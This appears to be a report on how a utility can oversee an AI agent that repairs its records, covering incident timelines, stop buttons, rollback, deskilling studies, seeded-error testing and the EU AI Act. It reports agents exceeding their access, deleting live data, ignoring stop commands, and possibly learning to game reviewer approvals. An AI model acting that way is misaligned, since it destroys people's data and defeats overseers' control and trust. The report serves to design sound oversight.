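with each t in minutes. Working evenly round the clock, the utility's agent makes about 278 repairs in ten minutes. (The utility and its figures are invented.) On a normal day, those 278 would probably all be sound. After a bad software update they might all be wrong. If the update arrived at six on a Friday evening and nobody looked until six on Monday morning, there would be 100,000 wrong repairs. A faster stop button would hardly reduce that total, because almost the whole delay comes before anyone notices.

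People need to be able to respond before a change causes harm, and the agent's normal pace can also mislead them about how much time they have. A single database command can change every row of a table at once, but some harm takes longer to follow. Merging the two Robert Hales' records, for example, causes no harm until the next bill or shut-off warning.

### PocketOS: nine seconds

PocketOS sells booking software to car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for tests. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the live database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

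| When | What happened | Could a person have stepped in? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | PocketOS created an access token, a password for software, to manage its web domains. The token also allowed deletions. | Yes, by creating a narrower token |
| Friday afternoon | The agent searched for a token and found this one in an unrelated file. | Only by reading each step as it happened |
| Nine seconds on Friday | One command deleted the live volume. | No |
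| Within ten minutes | Crane alerted Railway's chief executive. | Yes, to start the recovery |
| Saturday | PocketOS ran on a backup three months old, while its customers pieced bookings together by hand. | Yes, if Railway had found its other copies sooner |
| Sunday | Railway restored the data. | |

Crane watched it happen at his computer, but he told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he realised something was wrong only when he began to get text messages about failing systems.

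Many early reports treated the data as lost because Crane wrote his post when the three-month-old backup was the best he had. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the company has since restored all the customer's data. Railway has an interest in that version, but Crane, who had publicly attacked the company and contacted lawyers, confirmed the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes his post and describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

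*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. But Crane had alerted the chief executive on Friday and received a reply. Most of the two days seem to have passed before the right people took up the problem, so the utility should know in advance whom to call at its hosting company on a Saturday.

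### Amazon Web Services: a repair by hand

The failures at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Knight Capital involved conventional automation, not AI agents, but staff faced the same problem: the systems had done their damage before staff understood what was happening.

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS rents to other companies, and many other AWS services depend on it. Programs find DynamoDB through records in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the automation that maintains these records failed in October 2025.

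One program, the Planner, regularly drew up a new plan of addresses. Three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Before starting, each Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the one in use. That night one Enactor was unusually slow, and while it worked through its list, another installed a much newer plan. The slow Enactor's check was now out of date, so it overwrote the main record with its old plan. The faster Enactor then ran a routine clean-up, which deleted the old plan along with every address for the service. The missing plan also blocked all further automatic updates, so staff had to correct the records by hand.

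| Pacific time, 19–20 October | What happened | Could a person have stepped in? |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The clean-up removed the addresses, and programs could no longer connect. | No |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identified the cause. | Yes, to begin the repair |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finished restoring the addresses. A backlog then overwhelmed the system that starts virtual servers. | Yes, but they had no procedure for it |
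| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limited incoming work and restarted machines. | They did, and it worked |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detected that a safety mechanism was taking healthy equipment out of service. | Yes |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switched the mechanism off. | They did, and it worked |
| 2:20 p.m. | The disruption ended. | |

Engineers took 50 minutes to find the cause and just over two and a half hours to restore the addresses. The after-effects lasted almost another 12 hours. During the outage, the system that starts virtual servers lost contact with the machines it managed. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to reconnect to all of them, but so many were waiting that attempts expired before they finished, and each expired attempt created more work.

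### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, investigated a failure at the firm on 1 August 2012. The settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The function divided a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market, using a counter to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function.

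In July 2012 Knight Capital installed new code meant to replace an old function, and reused the switch that had once turned the old function on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers.

| When | What happened | Could a person have stepped in? |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installed the new code on seven of eight servers. | Yes, a second technician could have checked |
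| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function. | Yes, for an hour and a half |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without end. Senior staff saw large positions building up. | Yes, by disconnecting the system |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff searched for the cause while the system kept trading. | Yes, in the same way |

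The system turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of over $10 million a minute for 45 minutes.

Unlike Crane, Knight's staff had time to act, but the e-mails were not designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, the technology team tried to find the fault before stopping the system. The SEC found that the team needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. A team that is allowed to stop a system first and investigate afterwards can leave t_understand out of the formula above. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings.

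At the utility, an unnecessary ten-minute stop would do little harm. It would delay 278 repairs, but most of the old values have already been wrong for months. Any reviewer should therefore be able to stop the agent without asking a manager. Deciding whether to stop automation is harder when it keeps a service running. AWS describes its address automation as crucial for adding capacity and handling broken hardware, so switching it off is also risky.

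### What would have helped without a fast response

Several measures limit damage even when nobody reacts in time. The table gives their likely effect in the three cases, inferred from the published accounts.

| Measure | PocketOS | AWS | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | A token for domains alone would have prevented the deletion | Little effect, since the automation's job was to change these records | Little effect, since the system's job was to send orders |
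| Rate limit | No effect on a single command | Would have eased the later backlogs | Would have reduced the loss |
| Automatic cut-off | Too late, unless it blocked the command itself | A refusal to publish an empty record might have avoided the outage | A stop once customers' orders were full would have prevented most of the loss |
| Trial on a small share | Little effect, since the task already belonged in a test environment | Probably little, since the fault depended on rare timing | A few live orders of the new kind would probably have exposed the fault |
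| Delayed deletion | Time to cancel | Old addresses would have stayed in use, and some might have worked | No effect |
| Separate backups | Copies beyond the deletion's reach made recovery possible | A saved set of addresses might have shortened the repair | No effect on completed trades |
| Change log | A copy elsewhere could have filled the three-month gap | Could have helped engineers find the cause | A record of each server's code would have shown the missed one |

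No single measure would have helped much in all three cases, so the utility needs several, and each has weaknesses of its own.

**Permissions.** Crane complained that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but conceded that the token creation process did not make that option obvious. Railway accepted the deletion command because it carried a valid token, although Mondaq's legal commentary calls the command "unauthenticated". A stricter login therefore would not have helped. The agent's rules told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but they did not prevent the deletion.

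The utility could give its agent a database login that can change only certain columns and can't delete rows. It also has to keep other passwords where the agent can't access them. PocketOS had not given its agent the domain token, but the agent searched for a token itself.

A rate limit should count rows rather than commands, because one command can change thousands of rows. If the utility allows 30 rows a minute, the agent can make 43,200 repairs a day, slightly more than it needs. If someone stops the agent within ten minutes of a fault starting, at most 300 rows will be wrong. The limit doesn't stop a fault that nobody notices, so the agent could still spoil 108,000 rows over a 60-hour weekend.

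**Automatic cut-offs.** A cut-off stops the system when a measurement passes a limit. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where its unexplained positions collected, but nothing happened when the account went over it. The firm ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they had all built up in that account at an even pace, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. The screen that senior staff were watching did not display the limits, gave no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy.

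The cut-off for mergers could use the count of accounts with more than one active meter from the supervisor's screen. Suppose each of the 12 wrong mergers a day raises this count by one and correct mergers don't change it. A rule that halts all mergers once the count has risen by six in one clock hour would then halt them by chance about once in eight years. If an update made every merger wrong, the count would rise by six within about an hour, and the rule would stop the agent even if everyone was asleep.

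A cut-off can also do damage when its measurements are wrong. At AWS, new servers failed health checks because the servers' network settings had not arrived yet. The safety mechanism then removed working equipment, which left some customers with too little capacity. AWS is adding a limit on how much the mechanism can remove. The utility's cut-off should likewise be limited to stopping the agent, because if it also reversed recent repairs automatically, a false alarm could put thousands of wrong postcodes back.

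Both the cut-off and the stop button need to work from outside the agent, by withdrawing its database access, because a message asking it to stop may not be enough. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, let an assistant called OpenClaw manage her e-mail. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages despite her commands to stop, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*.

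Yue had first tried the assistant on a test mailbox, where it worked. Knight had installed its code on a few servers at a time, but the orders that triggered the fault were for a trading programme that began only on 1 August. A trial can find only faults that occur under its conditions, so the utility should test each new version of its agent on a small random share of the day's real repairs. If the new version gets 1% of repairs wrong and reviewers recognise 40% of the errors they read, a trial of 400 repairs has about an 80% chance of revealing the fault before the new version handles the other 39,600.

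A test copy has to be completely separate from the live files. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a developer told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live files. When the agent cleared out the test folder, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files. The clean-up took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The account relies on the developer's own Reddit post, which has since been deleted.

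With delayed deletion, the system marks data as deleted and hides it, but keeps it for a set time. Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but commands that programs sent directly, including the agent's, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to those commands and to deleting backups. At the utility, the delay should be enforced in the database, where every program has to obey it.

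The length of the delay matters too. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. But if the utility's agent deletes something at five on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours end on Sunday, before the staff return, so a week would be safer.

**Separate backups.** The developer who lost 48,218 files also lost the version history that could have restored them, because it was stored alongside them. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted the notes of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, while he was at lunch, but that he recovered them from Dropbox, an online storage service.

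A live copy that updates automatically can't replace a backup, because it repeats any deletion. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted an Australian investment fund's data, including the copies in other regions. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), the fund recovered its data only because it had a backup with another company. The utility should keep at least one backup with a different supplier, under a login that neither the agent nor its everyday administrators can use.

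### When stopping leaves a job half done

Stopping an agent partway through a correct repair can cause harm. Suppose another invented customer, Ann Birch, really does have two accounts, and the agent is right to merge them. It closes the older account, moves her meter to the newer one and then moves her direct debit. If a supervisor stops the agent after the first step, her meter belongs to no open account and she gets no bills. If the supervisor stops it after the second step, she gets bills but the utility no longer collects her payments, and in time it may send her a shut-off warning.

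Databases avoid this with transactions. A transaction groups several changes and makes them permanent only when the program sends a final command, called a commit. If the program stops before then, the database discards the whole group. Ann Birch would have either two complete accounts or one, no matter when the supervisor pressed the button. Each merger should have its own transaction, because if the agent put a whole day's repairs into one, a stop in the evening would discard the day's work, and clerks might be unable to edit the affected records while the transaction was open.

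The AWS failure shows that transactions don't prevent every timing problem. Each Enactor updated each address record in a transaction, so no record was half written. But it had checked the age of its plan long before, outside those transactions. Similarly, if the utility's agent reads a telephone number at 10:00 and the customer calls with a new one at 10:10, a correction the agent writes at 10:20 could overwrite the new number. To prevent this, the agent's command should change the number only if it is still the one the agent read.

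A transaction also covers only what is inside the database, so it can't undo an instruction sent to a bank or a letter that has already gone to the printer. One solution is for the agent to write outgoing messages to a waiting list in the same transaction as the repair. A separate program sends them after the commit, and if the database discards the repair, it discards the messages too. This keeps the messages consistent with the repair, but both can still be wrong. The Hales' mistaken merger, for example, could commit without a database error, and the program could then send a letter confirming it.

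### Going back to an earlier state

Once the agent has stopped, staff have to reverse the changes it completed (rollback). They can do this more precisely with a change log than by restoring last night's backup, which would also erase the clerks' later entries. For every change, the log records the old value, the new value, the time and the job that made it. The agent must be able to add entries to the log but not edit existing ones.

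Suppose the agent has put 1,200 telephone numbers into the wrong format, and 30 of those customers have since given the utility a new number. The rollback program goes through the log from the latest change to the earliest. For 1,170 customers, the table still contains the agent's value, so the program puts the old one back. It passes the other 30 to a clerk, because restoring their old numbers would overwrite correct information.

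Rollback can make a failure worse, as it did at Knight. While the eighth server was sending orders endlessly, staff removed the new code from the other seven, which had been working correctly. Customers' orders still carried the switch setting that turned on the old function, so those seven began to do the same. The previous version was no longer safe because the incoming orders had changed. Before the utility returns to an older version of its agent, it should check that the older version can read the tables in their current form.

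A restored database also may not match systems that nobody rolled back. On the Saturday after the deletion, PocketOS's newest customers were missing from its three-month-old backup, but the payment company Stripe was still charging them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. Before restoring anything, the utility should list the systems that have received data since the backup, such as the billing program, the bank and the firm that prints its letters.

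An untested backup may not be usable. Railway customer mycal2 reported in *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* that restoring a backup produced a volume that never connected to the database and that the system later deleted. Railway's staff eventually recovered the data by another route and admitted that the normal restore could never have worked. AWS had not rehearsed its recovery either. At 2:25 a.m., its engineers had no established procedure for the backlog, and they tried several remedies before one worked. The company is now building tests for that kind of recovery.

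Rehearsals also carry some risk. In October 2011, ten months before its trading collapse, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery exercise with test data. One of its desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

The utility could rehearse the recovery every month on a spare server not connected to billing or the telephone system. Staff would restore the latest backup, reverse 100 logged mergers, compare the accounts with the originals and time the whole exercise. If it takes nine hours, they know that a recovery started on Friday morning won't finish before that afternoon's billing run.

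### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores records, but it can't reverse what people and other systems have already done in response to them. Knight could not simply delete four million trades with other firms. In 37 stocks, its orders had made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so other investors had paid more or received less than they would have otherwise. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers had already spent a Saturday serving drivers at the counter without any record of the drivers' bookings.

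If the utility sends wrong bills to 90,000 customers, it has to write to everyone, refund those who have paid and deal with anyone whose account went overdrawn. If the agent sends medical notes to the printing firm, the firm can delete the file, but the utility can't be certain that nobody read or copied it. And if the father at 14 Mill Lane loses his water because the warnings went to his son, splitting the accounts again won't make up for a missed dialysis session.

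For effects like these, the utility can gain time by waiting before it uses a repaired record. It could hold bills for a day after each billing run while a program compares the totals with last month's. It could leave repaired records out of files for outside firms until the next check. Before cutting off anyone's water, it could look in the change log for repairs to that customer's account in the past three months. If there are any, it could have someone telephone both the old number and the new one, or knock on the door.

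## Keeping supervisors competent and testing what they catch

To separate two wrongly merged accounts by hand, the utility needs people who know how customers, meters and bills are linked. (The utility and its figures are invented.) Its current reviewers learnt this by repairing records for years. The agent now does almost all of that work, so they practise less, and the people the utility hires next year may never do it.

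### Why the remaining work gets harder

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the same problem in process plants and cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. But skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, but after a long period of only monitoring may overshoot and keep correcting, as a beginner does. When the operator has to take over, the plant is probably behaving strangely, so the work requires more skill than on an ordinary day.

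Knowledge fades in a similar way. People quickly recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge expected little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Operators also need time to build situation awareness, so on manually controlled plants some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

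At the utility, a clerk who merged the wrong accounts used to find out when the customer rang to complain. After a few calls, the clerk learned which streets had annexes. A reviewer who approves the agent's merger may never hear of the complaint, because it goes to the billing department. The utility could restore some of this learning cheaply by sending every complaint about a merged account to the reviewer who approved it.

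Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day, supervised by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", and that later operators would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

She also thought a person could not properly check a computer's decisions if the computer was there because human judgement wasn't good enough. This is less of a problem for the Hales' merger. The agent works faster than a reviewer, but a reviewer can get evidence the agent lacks, for instance by telephoning both men.

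### Evidence from doctors

The best-known evidence that AI weakens existing skills comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen, then used it on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared the detection rate in examinations without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

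The 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

Other things also changed in the same months. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time inspecting the bowel, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. The drop was also largest in the centres that started with the highest rates, which can happen by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*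 (2026), which summarises the published objections, considers this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues think it unlikely that such experienced doctors' skills would change much in that time, although they say this to rule out other trends. They suspect that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors' habits changed more than their ability did, and a change of habit may be easier to reverse.

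Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

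| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly before and after the software. The trial can't rule out a moderate loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise.

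The Polish study tested doctors who were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, who share an author with the Polish study, suggest that the effect may disappear after people stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

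*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill. At least two other studies are relevant, the Norwegian trial and *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2026), which Pedersen and colleagues discuss. The second found that detection rates without the software did not decline after its introduction, but the study ran for three years, so the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss. The utility's situation is closer to the Polish one than the Norwegian one, because its reviewers would handle some records unaided while the agent continued to handle the rest.

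### Evidence from programmers

Researchers have run experiments with programmers to test whether people learn a skill, or understand their own work, when AI does much of it for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI assistance. Those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding faults. They were not significantly faster on average.

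InfoQ (2026) reports that the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers and puts the gap in the final quiz at 17%. Engineer's Codex puts it at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15% of the scale, and reports that it was widest on debugging questions. Debugging is the part of the quiz most like a supervisor's work. Engineers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who let it write the code scored below 40%. The engineers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

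*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand a program that an agent has written for them. In the study, 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. Others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own program while seeing only short extracts of it.

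The agent's users built a more accurate game in less time but did much worse on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When they then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the others, although they had started with better code. The agent showed them each edit to accept or reject and summarised its work, but reviewing the code did not give them the understanding that the others got from writing it. Students who pasted in their prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand least. In both groups, students who already knew more about web programming understood more.

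*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar gap in memory among 55 students. Right after the session, 85% of the students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who had used it. At a later test, 41% of the AI users could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. The students without AI worked nearly twice as long on one task, which probably explains part of the difference.

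These experiments did not follow people's existing skills over months of use, so they provide little evidence about whether an experienced reviewer forgets how to merge accounts. They are more relevant to the utility's future recruits, who would learn the job by approving an agent's proposals. A new reviewer should therefore spend some weeks repairing records by hand before approving any proposals.

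### Practice, rotation and pauses

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while the user of an agent has to authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They propose more than 20 measures, some from earlier research and some new. This is a position paper that argues for the measures and calls for others to test them, so the closest evidence comes from other kinds of work.

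| Measure | What the utility could do | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Reviewers judge a merger before they see the agent's proposal | An experiment with a simpler decision aid |
| Practice without the system | Reviewers handle some mergers from scratch every day | The Polish study, which gives reason for caution |
| Rotation | Reviewers alternate between approvals, audits and customers' calls | Research on radar watches |
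| Enforced breaks | The software closes the queue for ten minutes every hour | Swedish telephone nurses, whose judgements showed no benefit |
| Planted errors | Testers put known mistakes in the queue | Long use in airport security |

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three forms of deliberate delay in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants used an AI aid that was sometimes wrong to choose ingredients that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. They followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when the aid simply explained its suggestion, but they liked the most effective designs least. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this tension, which matters at the utility because reviewers under pressure will look for ways around a delay they dislike.

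Practice without the system may not be enough to preserve supervisors' skills. In the Polish study, the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies (648 of 1,382) without the software after it was introduced. If the drop in their detection rate was real and the software caused it, alternating between aided and unaided days did not prevent it. Alternating may still have made the drop smaller, but the study had no comparison group that used the software every day.

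Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies, with simulated faults that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

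Suppose each of the utility's reviewers decides ten of the day's 300 mergers from the records alone, before seeing the agent's proposal, and takes five minutes on each instead of three. That adds 80 minutes a day to the four-person team's 24 hours of review time. It also gives the utility an independent opinion on 40 mergers a day. For rarer problems, a trainer could damage a copy of the tables every few months and have the reviewers find and reverse the fault.

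### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Practice may keep reviewers competent, but it doesn't show how many wrong repairs they catch. Airports have long had the same problem, because real bombs in luggage are far too rare to use for measuring how well screeners find them. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software reveals it was a test and removes the picture, so the screener can examine the real bag. If the screener clears the bag, the software reports the miss.

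The utility could also add seeded errors to its review queue, but the measured catch rate depends heavily on which errors it chooses. For example, reviewers might catch 90% of obvious typing mistakes but only 20% of cases where the records of two people with the same name were merged. If 80% of the seeded errors were typing mistakes and the rest were these mergers, the test would give a catch rate of 76%. But if the agent's real errors were split evenly between the two, reviewers would catch only 55% of them. The utility should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of repair.

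Good sources of seeded errors are customer complaints and audits in which someone thoroughly checked a random sample of repairs, by telephone if necessary. A test built from mistakes that reviewers have caught before would be too easy, because it would leave out the ones they missed. A tester can turn a case from either source into a new one by changing the names and addresses. The person who writes the tests should not be one of the reviewers, and should retire each case after use so that nobody learns to recognise it.

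A seeded error must never reach a real customer's record, because leftover test data could cause a failure like Knight Capital's. The review software can show invented accounts alongside real ones but send decisions about the invented ones to a separate test database. The invented accounts need matching entries in every table a reviewer might open, since a missing meter history would reveal the test. Their telephone numbers should ring at the tester's desk. Every evening, the utility should run a query to confirm that no invented account has reached the billing tables.

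Counting only the errors that reviewers catch would reward people who refuse everything. The utility also has to measure false alarms, using sound mergers that it has already verified. Suppose two reviewers each judge 20 wrong mergers and 40 sound ones:

| Reviewer | Wrong mergers refused | Sound mergers refused | Sound mergers held up at that rate, out of 288 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 of 20 (70%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 14 |
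| B | 18 of 20 (90%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 144 |

If the whole team worked like B, it would stop two or three more of the day's 12 wrong mergers than if it worked like A, but it would hold up 130 more sound ones. Whether this is worth it depends on what happens to a refused merger. If the duplicate accounts just stay in place for another week, the delay does little harm, but if the customers have to be called, 144 calls a day would take most of the team's time.

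### How much 20 seeded errors can show

Reviewer A caught 14 of 20 errors, or 70%, but a catch rate measured on 20 errors is very uncertain. If x is the number caught, n the number seeded and p = x/n, a common formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 14 caught out of 20, this gives an interval of about 48% to 85%. If the whole team had that result, it could be missing about two to six of the 12 wrong mergers a day. Catching all 20 would still leave a lower limit of 84%. With 140 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%.

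If the utility seeds five wrong mergers a day, it needs four working days to collect 20 results for the team and 40 days to collect 200. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes 15 minutes a day, or about 1% of the team's time. A single reviewer sees only a quarter of these errors and would need 16 working days to reach 20. With so few results, someone who catches 17 of 20 isn't necessarily better than a colleague who catches 14, so the utility shouldn't rank its staff on such figures.

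Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But at a catch rate of 70%, the team would miss one or two of the five seeded errors on an ordinary day, so the utility would send someone for retraining almost daily. It makes more sense to tell reviewers about each miss immediately, so they can learn from it, and to change the workload or the screen if the team's catch rate falls over several weeks.

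### How seeding changes the reviewers

Seeding also makes errors more common, and the experiments with cluttered pictures showed that people find common errors more easily than rare ones. The effect should be small for mergers, because five seeded errors a day raise the share of wrong mergers only from 4% to 5.6%. Among the 1,080 other repairs that the team reads each day, fewer than one is normally wrong. If the utility adds one seeded error for every 50 of these, wrong repairs become about 30 times as common. The measured catch rate may then be much higher than the rate reviewers would achieve without seeding.

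This may help if the utility seeds errors permanently, because reviewers who look harder may also catch more real errors. But the measured rate applies only while the seeding continues. To see how much seeding affects the rate, the utility could seed errors often in some weeks and seldom in others. If reviewers catch a smaller share in the weeks with few seeded errors, they probably catch an even smaller share when none are seeded.

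Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer only added to the work. To avoid this, the utility should tell reviewers that testers plant errors, without revealing when, and should identify each planted error afterwards. Otherwise reviewers may think the agent is much worse than it is and start redoing sound repairs.

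### Approval rates, hours and confidence

Approval rates don't show what share of errors reviewers catch, and hours spent watching show only that someone was at the screen, though managers may prefer these figures because the software already collects them. Bainbridge noted that plants sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers' confidence is also an unreliable measure, since most of the programmers who missed silent errors were confident in their results.

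Mitchell and colleagues would also track whether reviewers spend less time on each item, disagree with the agent less often, or ask for less information when the stakes rise. These changes can be an early warning, but each can also have a harmless cause. The English screening experts got faster over a session without finding fewer cancers, and a reviewer may disagree less because the agent has improved. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people know managers judge them by it. If the utility rewarded longer reviews, its staff could leave each merger open for another minute.

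Approvals cause a further problem if the utility uses them to train its agent. A tired reviewer tends to approve proposals that are short, fluent and confident. If the training treats every approval as a success, the agent may learn to write such proposals whether or not they are right, which will make its mistakes harder to catch. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a risk but don't show it happening in a deployed system. The utility could reduce the risk by training only on repairs that someone has verified independently.

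### What the EU AI Act requires

In some settings, competent oversight is also a legal duty. Article 14 of the EU AI Act says that developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
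- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Oversight measures have to suit the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

For infrastructure, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers safety components in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. Its preamble gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. The utility's agent probably falls outside this list, because repairing customer records doesn't directly protect the pipes or anyone's safety. But wrongly merging records could still leave a dialysis patient without water, so the legal category is a poor guide to how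 carefully the utility should supervise the agent.

The duties for these listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as lifts, which already come under certain EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). As of October 2026, no one can yet enforce Article 14's requirements for these systems.

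European data protection law may matter to the utility sooner. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, points out that a token human review doesn't satisfy the law. If the utility let software decide whose water to cut off, this restriction could apply even if the AI Act did not.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and no method for testing one. The World Economic Forum piece therefore calls for rules that require people to demonstrate that they can override the system. One way to test this would be to plant errors and check whether staff catch them. A stop button and a training certificate alone wouldn't show whether a utility's staff can recognise when to use the button.

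### When a rule makes a bad system look safe

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. He found that the policies assume abilities people mostly lack, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that the oversight then fails to protect anyone and can do harm, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors point to the human reviewer instead of defending the system itself.

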